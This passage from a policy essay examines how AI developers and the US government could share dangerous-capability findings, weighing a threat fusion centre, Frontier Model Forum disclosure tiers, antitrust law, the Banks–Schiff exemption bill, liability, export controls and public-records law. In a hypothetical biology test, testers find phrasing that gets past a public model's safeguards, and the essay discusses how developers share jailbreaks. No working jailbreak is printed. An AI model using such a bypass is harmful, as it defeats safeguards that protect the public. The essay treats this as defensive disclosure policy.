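O'Brien and colleagues meant to improve a federal reporting requirement that President Biden had created by executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as Ropes & Gray recount. Trump's own order set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which handles only software flaws.

### Putting analysts in one room

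In response to the Mythos dispute, Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center, the American security term for a place where staff from several organisations combine what they know. She argues for it by contrasting biological attacks with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials have many examples to learn from and established ways to share them, whereas biological attacks are rare and most of what the government knows about people who might attempt one is classified.

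She expects models to approach the most serious biological thresholds soon and wants officials and developers to build working relationships before that happens. They could then combine what officials know about possible attackers with what developers know about their models.

A centre of this kind might handle a case as follows:

1. An intelligence agency learns that a group is trying to buy laboratory equipment but seems unable to grow a particular organism.
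2. A developer finds that its new model is unusually good at explaining failed experiments.
3. Cleared analysts from both sides compare the two facts and conclude that the model could help with the very step that is holding the group back.
4. They write a warning that leaves out the secret sources, and the developer's engineers use it to adjust their filters and monitoring.
5. The developer reports what the new monitoring finds, and the agency learns whether anyone is trying to get this kind of help.

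A clearinghouse would probably miss this connection if each report looked unremarkable by itself. It mainly passes reports from finders to defenders, whereas analysts in a fusion centre can ask one another questions. The fourth step resembles what the nuclear agency did when it turned secret knowledge into a list of warning signs for Anthropic.

The same features make the centre hard to set up. Analysts need security clearances, which take time to get and are often unavailable to foreign staff. Small developers may have nobody to send, and the government would have to decide whether to admit foreign companies. Information about users could also reach intelligence agencies with little public scrutiny, so the centre would need rules about what companies may reveal about people who have broken no law.

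Trust is the largest obstacle, as Hersman acknowledges. After June 2026, a company might hesitate to have its analysts work beside officials whose colleagues could use a finding to take its model off the market. The centre would work better if its staff had no part in enforcement and if companies knew which findings they would have to pass on. But officials who learned of an imminent attack could hardly withhold that from the agencies able to stop the model, so no rule could completely separate the centre's work from enforcement.

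### Mend the old channels or build new ones?

Meserole argued for existing channels, mainly on grounds of speed, when he addressed Congress on June 4, eight days before the export controls. He had in mind the developers' agreements with CAISI, the Forum's own exchange and the ISACs of other industries. He also asked that the channels carry a few useful warnings instead of a growing mass of technical information.

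His argument about volume is good, particularly for O'Brien's clearinghouse, because a coordinator with a small staff could do more with ten well-documented findings than with a thousand routine test scores. His argument about speed is somewhat weaker than it was in June. The main government channel on his list has been without a permanent head, has stopped publishing and may lose senior staff to the White House. Building on it is still faster than starting from nothing, but only if someone fixes these problems first.

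Hersman overstates the problem when she writes that companies and the government have no established way to share information about biological risks. Companies can share information about these risks through the Forum's exchange, and CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general. The existing channels lack a regular flow of threat information from the government back to developers and an agreed procedure for the days after an alarming result. Neither necessarily requires a new institution. Congress could provide most of what O'Brien and Hersman want by giving CAISI a secure budget, a legal duty to publish short verdicts, and a few security-cleared analysts from the intelligence agencies.

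Congress would also have to decide what happens to information that companies volunteer. Meserole asked for clear rules on when agencies might have to disclose it to the public, and for guidance on what companies may tell one another under competition and export-control law.

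## What limits sharing: hazardous information, competition law and liability

The result of a capability test can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. Researchers call such a result an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

Suppose an attacker knows ten possible ways around an obstacle. Only one works, and each takes three months to try. If the attacker tries them in random order, then

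**average time to success = (number of approaches + 1) ÷ 2 × time per attempt**

| What the attacker learns from published tests | Approaches left | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 16.5 months |
| Five of the approaches fail | 5 | 9 months |
| Which approach works | 1 | 3 months |

A list of failures alone would save this attacker more than seven months. A result can also show attackers which model to use, or draw their attention to a subject they had ignored.

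### Who gets which details

Developers can reduce the hazard by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The three tiers for biological test results mentioned earlier come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which the Forum published on March 18, 2025, ten days before announcing the information-sharing agreement. The brief divides 18 kinds of information among them:

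- **Public:** the research question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results. These networks can include other developers, government agencies, selected researchers and important suppliers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets. Only those who need this information to act on it should get it, such as the developer, the tester or a national security agency.

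Developers are to share information more widely only when they are confident that doing so won't create a hazard. For eight of the 18 kinds, the right tier can depend on what the test finds.

In a hypothetical test, 40 biologists each try to explain why an experiment with a harmless microbe failed. Of the 20 who use a new model, 14 succeed, compared with 6 of the 20 who don't. Most of the gain comes from diagnosing one type of fault. The testers also find a way of phrasing requests that gets the same help from the public version of the model, despite its safeguards.

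| Part of the finding | Public | Other developers | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and the participants' training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 14 of 20 against 6 of 20 | Probably, or only "a large gain" | Yes | Yes |
| The type of fault the model helped with | No | Yes, if the detail isn't too hazardous | Yes |
| How the testers brought out the model's full ability | Hours spent and general approach | More detail | More detail |
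| The test questions | One example, without hazardous details | Only if they need them for their own tests | Only if it needs them to act |
| The phrasing that gets past the safeguards | No | That such a weakness exists, but not how to use it | Only if it needs it to act |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the Forum's own exchange, in which members share jailbreaks. Under the brief's general rule, the other five companies would learn that some model has a weakness, but not which model or how the jailbreak works. The exception for those who need the information probably covers companies whose models might be vulnerable to the same phrasing, since they can't test for a jailbreak they haven't seen. But the sender can't always know in advance which companies those are.

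The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A deadline makes more sense for a flaw in one company's filter than for knowledge about biology, which a software update can't make harmless.

Deciding whether to name the model is also difficult. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help reduce the risk. But in the same brief, it advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that discovers such a weakness in a released model has to choose between the two recommendations.

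### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't check a result without knowing how the developer got it. In the invented trial, they would want to know whether the two groups were equally experienced and whether the 20 biologists without the model could search the web. The Forum acknowledges that openness helps other researchers repeat a study and judge its methods, and that it builds public trust.

Secrecy can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose developers run ten trials, and the model raises people's success rate by 2 percentage points in seven of them and by 20 in the other three. The average gain is 7.4 points, but if the developers publish only the seven reassuring results, outsiders will calculate an average of 2.

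The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This seems sensible for any single result, but it means that the public gets the least detail about the most dangerous models, which comparisons of published studies need to take into account.

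Commercial secrecy makes this worse. The brief puts methods too hazardous to publish in the same tier as merely proprietary ones, so a reader can't tell why a company withheld something. Companies could at least state the reason, and they could let an independent specialist read the full report and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* says the Forum already has experts review its own biological publications for hazards before release, but reviewing a report for hazards is different from checking whether it is right.

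### What US competition law forbids

Even a harmless message can cause legal trouble when one competitor sends it to another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break it.

Courts treat some agreements as unlawful in themselves, or "per se", including deals between rivals to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. If two developers agree to charge $30 a month for their chatbots, a judge won't ask whether the price was fair or the reason good.

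For most other agreements, courts weigh the effects under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

1. The person suing shows that the agreement harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the companies could have got those benefits in a less harmful way.

Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason. They can also be evidence of a secret agreement, especially if the companies discuss future prices or plans and then all do the same thing.

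The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce these laws, issued a policy statement on sharing cyber threat information in April 2014. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies consider properly designed sharing unlikely to raise competition concerns and think it can greatly improve security. The statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but does not offer the same reassurance about exchanging prices, costs, customer details, output or business plans.

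Congress created a legal exemption for sharing cyber threat information in 2015. It did not write the exemption with AI models in mind, and biological test results don't fit easily into a category designed for malicious software.

### A jailbreak, a test result and a delay

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies share or agree to do.

| Case | What it means for competition | Legal risk |
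|---|---|---|
| One developer sends another a jailbreak and a fix | Reveals little about products or plans | Low |
| One developer tells another what its unreleased model can do | Reveals how good a future product will be | Uncertain |
| Several developers agree to delay their models | Keeps new products from customers | High |

A jailbreak resembles the technical information described in the 2014 statement, because the recipient learns how an attack works and can block it. A jailbreak for biological requests isn't a cyber threat in the usual sense, but the same reasoning applies, since sharing it improves security without revealing the sender's planned prices or launch dates.

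A capability result is harder to classify because it can reveal both a danger and a future product to a rival. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can now do laboratory planning that would take an expert a week, a rival might strengthen its safeguards, but it might also change its launch date. Mondaq lists model capabilities, release timing and investment in training among the subjects that come closer to the limits of competition law.

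The sender can lower this risk by leaving out dates and prices and by sending the result only to safety staff. The Forum's limits on how recipients may use information also help. But lawyers usually consider old, combined data safer than recent data about one company, whereas a safety team needs a specific warning as early as possible. A company could reduce its legal risk by waiting six months and averaging its result with others, but the warning would then be almost useless.

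An agreement to delay carries the most legal risk of the three because it directly limits what customers can buy. If three companies heard about the same biological risk and agreed to hold back their next models for 60 days, a court might treat the agreement as a restriction on output, which can be unlawful in itself, or it might weigh the effects. Even if the court weighed the effects, the companies would struggle to use safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe work. The Court did not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

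The companies could argue that preventing a disaster keeps customers' trust and so helps the market, but the engineers made a similar argument and lost.

Each of the three companies could lawfully read the warning and decide alone to wait. But to an outsider, a private warning followed by three delays would look much like an agreement. A careful company would therefore record its own reasons and avoid discussing its launch date with the others. It then couldn't ask whether they would wait too, the thing it would most want to know if it feared losing customers to them.

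### Amodei asks for a waiver

In the autumn of 2026, Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion. PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies objected that the waiver could strengthen the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request by AI companies, which asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together.

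Officials past and present were sceptical:

- **Andrew Ferguson** of the FTC directed his complaint about "moat digging" at companies that want both regulation and an exemption. He also doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- **Stanley Woodward**, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work. He pointed to the 2014 statement and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.
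- **Lina Khan**, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products and make no exception for AI.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on security, so such cooperation needs no exemption.

Kanter's argument is convincing for jailbreaks and most test results, but it doesn't settle the question of delays, because a company acting alone can make its own model safe but can't reduce the risk from a rival's. Khan's argument has a similar gap. Laws on defective products mostly work after someone has been hurt, and a biological attack could do enormous damage before any court heard the case.

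Ferguson's suspicion is also strongest for delays. Suppose one of three companies is two months behind. A joint 60-day pause would let it catch up and, if newcomers had to pause too, would protect the other two from being overtaken by one. All three would gain commercially even if the safety concern were real. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The mixed motives are a good reason to have someone other than the companies check the safety case, but they don't show that the case is false.

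### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) had been trying to create an exemption before the argument became public. On July 13 they filed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record for that day notes that the amendment would "lie on the table", which is routine for a new amendment and does not mean it was defeated.

Ten days later the senators introduced a similar text as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It went to the Judiciary Committee, according to *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) on wtfvote.us, an unofficial tracking site.

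The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance on defined security risks, including the risk that a model helps people with CBRN weapons or offensive cyber weapons. They could also agree to delay or limit a model to reduce those risks, as long as they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

Several conditions apply:

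- Safety must be the "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the conduct serving any other purpose.
- A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls against other uses.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. They need to show that this is more likely than not.
- The attorney general can still ask a court to stop an arrangement that would probably increase security risks overall.

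This approach seems reasonable for sharing information. A company that sends a jailbreak to a rival's security team could meet the conditions fairly easily. The exclusive-purpose test would be much harder to apply to delays, because almost any joint delay also affects who leads the market. The companies in the 60-day example might have to persuade a court that their commercial gain was only a side effect.

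The bill also protects competition less fully when companies agree on a delay than when they share information. It states that the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but that statement refers only to the part on sharing information. Companies that used a delay as cover for fixing prices would presumably still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the statement to both parts.

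*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and copying, and its summary doesn't mention agreed delays. Google supports the bill. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, also supports it because it expects hospitals and patients to benefit when developers can talk more freely. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that the bill would also remove an excuse for companies to stay silent. This may be its most useful effect, since outsiders can't tell whether a company stayed silent out of fear of the law or commercial interest.

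It is unclear whether the attempt to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill succeeded. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, which suggests that they later lost it. In early December, congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. They had agreed to include three measures restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but there was no public confirmation that the antitrust exemption would return.

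### Most experts prefer guidance

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which its panel of competition experts answered a question about AI companies that slow or coordinate new releases for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. *AI & Antitrust* doesn't name the experts or say how many answered, so the result shows which arguments specialists find persuasive rather than how the profession would vote.

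One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Another feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can withdraw or change their guidance. The same expert cited the engineers' case as a reason not to let agencies trade off competition against safety. At least one participant thought companies needed an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

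Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

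Delay is a problem, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for prompt replies. If an answer took four months, two new models would probably have taken the lead by then, based on Epoch AI's seven-week median. Developers could avoid this by asking about a type of exchange instead of a single finding, so that one favourable letter would cover many warnings. For example, the Forum's members could describe how they would share test results, who would read them and what they would leave out.

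In July, the agencies were also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They last issued such guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance specific to AI safety. Neither document appears to have come out by early December.

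Even then, guidance wouldn't stop customers, competitors or states from suing, because it only describes how federal agencies intend to use their powers. Courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. Companies' lawyers will notice the suit whatever its merits, because plaintiffs who win private antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

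Guidance is probably enough for sharing jailbreaks and carefully prepared test results, where the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly lack certainty. It can't do much for agreements to delay jointly, because an agency can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If several developers should wait, a regulator with the power to order a delay would be better than a private agreement. The regulator could hear the safety evidence, apply the same rule to newcomers and explain its decision in public. Until such a regulator exists, the choice is between a notice system like the one Banks and Schiff propose and leaving each company to decide alone.

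### When a warning becomes evidence

An antitrust exemption wouldn't protect companies from other lawsuits. If a model helps someone cause harm, the victims may argue that its developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution when

**cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm**

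Suppose a better filter costs $5 million and the possible harm is $1 billion. If the company reasonably puts the probability at 0.2%, the expected harm is $2 million, and it can defend a decision not to install the filter. Then a rival warns it that similar models are much more dangerous than expected, which raises the reasonable estimate to 2% and the expected harm to $20 million. If the company ignores the warning, it is in a worse legal position than if it had never received one.

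A message describing a danger in the sender's own model also creates a record that the company knew about the danger, and a court can order the company to hand that record over. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to say less or to phone instead of writing, which makes it harder for the recipient to use the information accurately.

However, staying silent protects a company less than it might seem to, because a court can also demand the original test results. A company that warned others and fixed the problem can use its messages to show that it acted responsibly. Liability therefore discourages sharing mainly when a company has found a danger and doesn't intend to do much about it.

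The 2015 cybersecurity law gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared threat information under its rules. Banks and Schiff's bill borrows several definitions from that law but protects companies only from antitrust claims. Lawmakers could extend the older protection to AI findings. More narrowly, they could stop victims from using a shared warning as proof of negligence while leaving the company responsible for the harm. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs. A victim generally can't use a later repair to prove that the owner had been careless, because that would give people a reason not to fix things.

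### A message to London

Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under US rules, sending controlled technical information abroad counts as an export, and so does giving it to certain foreign nationals inside the United States (a "deemed export"). AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even an exchange among the Forum's six American members could fall under these rules.

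A simple test score is unlikely to be controlled, but a detailed account of how a model solved a problem in producing a dangerous organism might be. An engineer who wants to send such an account may not know whether it is controlled, and asking the lawyers takes time. The cautious choice is to remove the technical details, but the recipient often needs them to repeat the test.

Export law and the Forum's reporting tiers also treat private sharing differently. Information that a company has lawfully published generally falls outside the main export regulations, but the same information may fall within them if the company instead sends it privately to a foreign colleague. The tiers favour private channels for hazardous details because fewer people see them. This difference doesn't justify publishing such details, but it shows why companies want rules written for this kind of exchange.

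The government could publish a list of what developers may share without a licence, such as test scores, general methods and descriptions of safeguards. It could also approve certain recipients in advance, including allied governments' testing institutes. Meserole asked Congress only for clearer guidance, which would be quicker to provide. These measures would not remove the worry, left by the Mythos dispute, that officials might respond to a finding by restricting the model itself.

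### Who can request the file

A developer that tells a government agency about a danger also has to think about public-records law. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its documents. The act exempts classified material, as well as trade secrets and confidential business information. The business exemption would probably cover many test results, but an agency or court decides this only after someone makes a request, so the developer can't be certain when it sends the document. A dangerous finding also doesn't always count as a business secret.

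Meserole's request for clear disclosure rules covers anything companies volunteer, but the U.S. Senate bill covers only notices of a joint delay. It would require the Justice Department to withhold every such notice from the public. The bill wouldn't protect an ordinary capability finding sent to CAISI or another agency, which is the kind of report companies are most likely to make.

The protection seems too broad for delays. Several of the largest AI companies could agree to hold back their models, and the public might never learn of the agreement or the reason for it. Journalists and smaller competitors would find it hard to challenge an agreement they didn't know existed. The bill could instead require the Justice Department to publish the companies' names and the length of the delay immediately, and a summary of the risk after a fixed period. The hazardous details could stay secret for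 as long as necessary.

The bill would also let the department use a notice for only one purpose, deciding whether to seek a court order against the companies. On a plain reading, antitrust lawyers who received a detailed warning about a biological weapons capability couldn't pass it to health or security agencies. Congress could fix this by letting the department share a notice, in confidence, with the agencies that handle the danger it describes.
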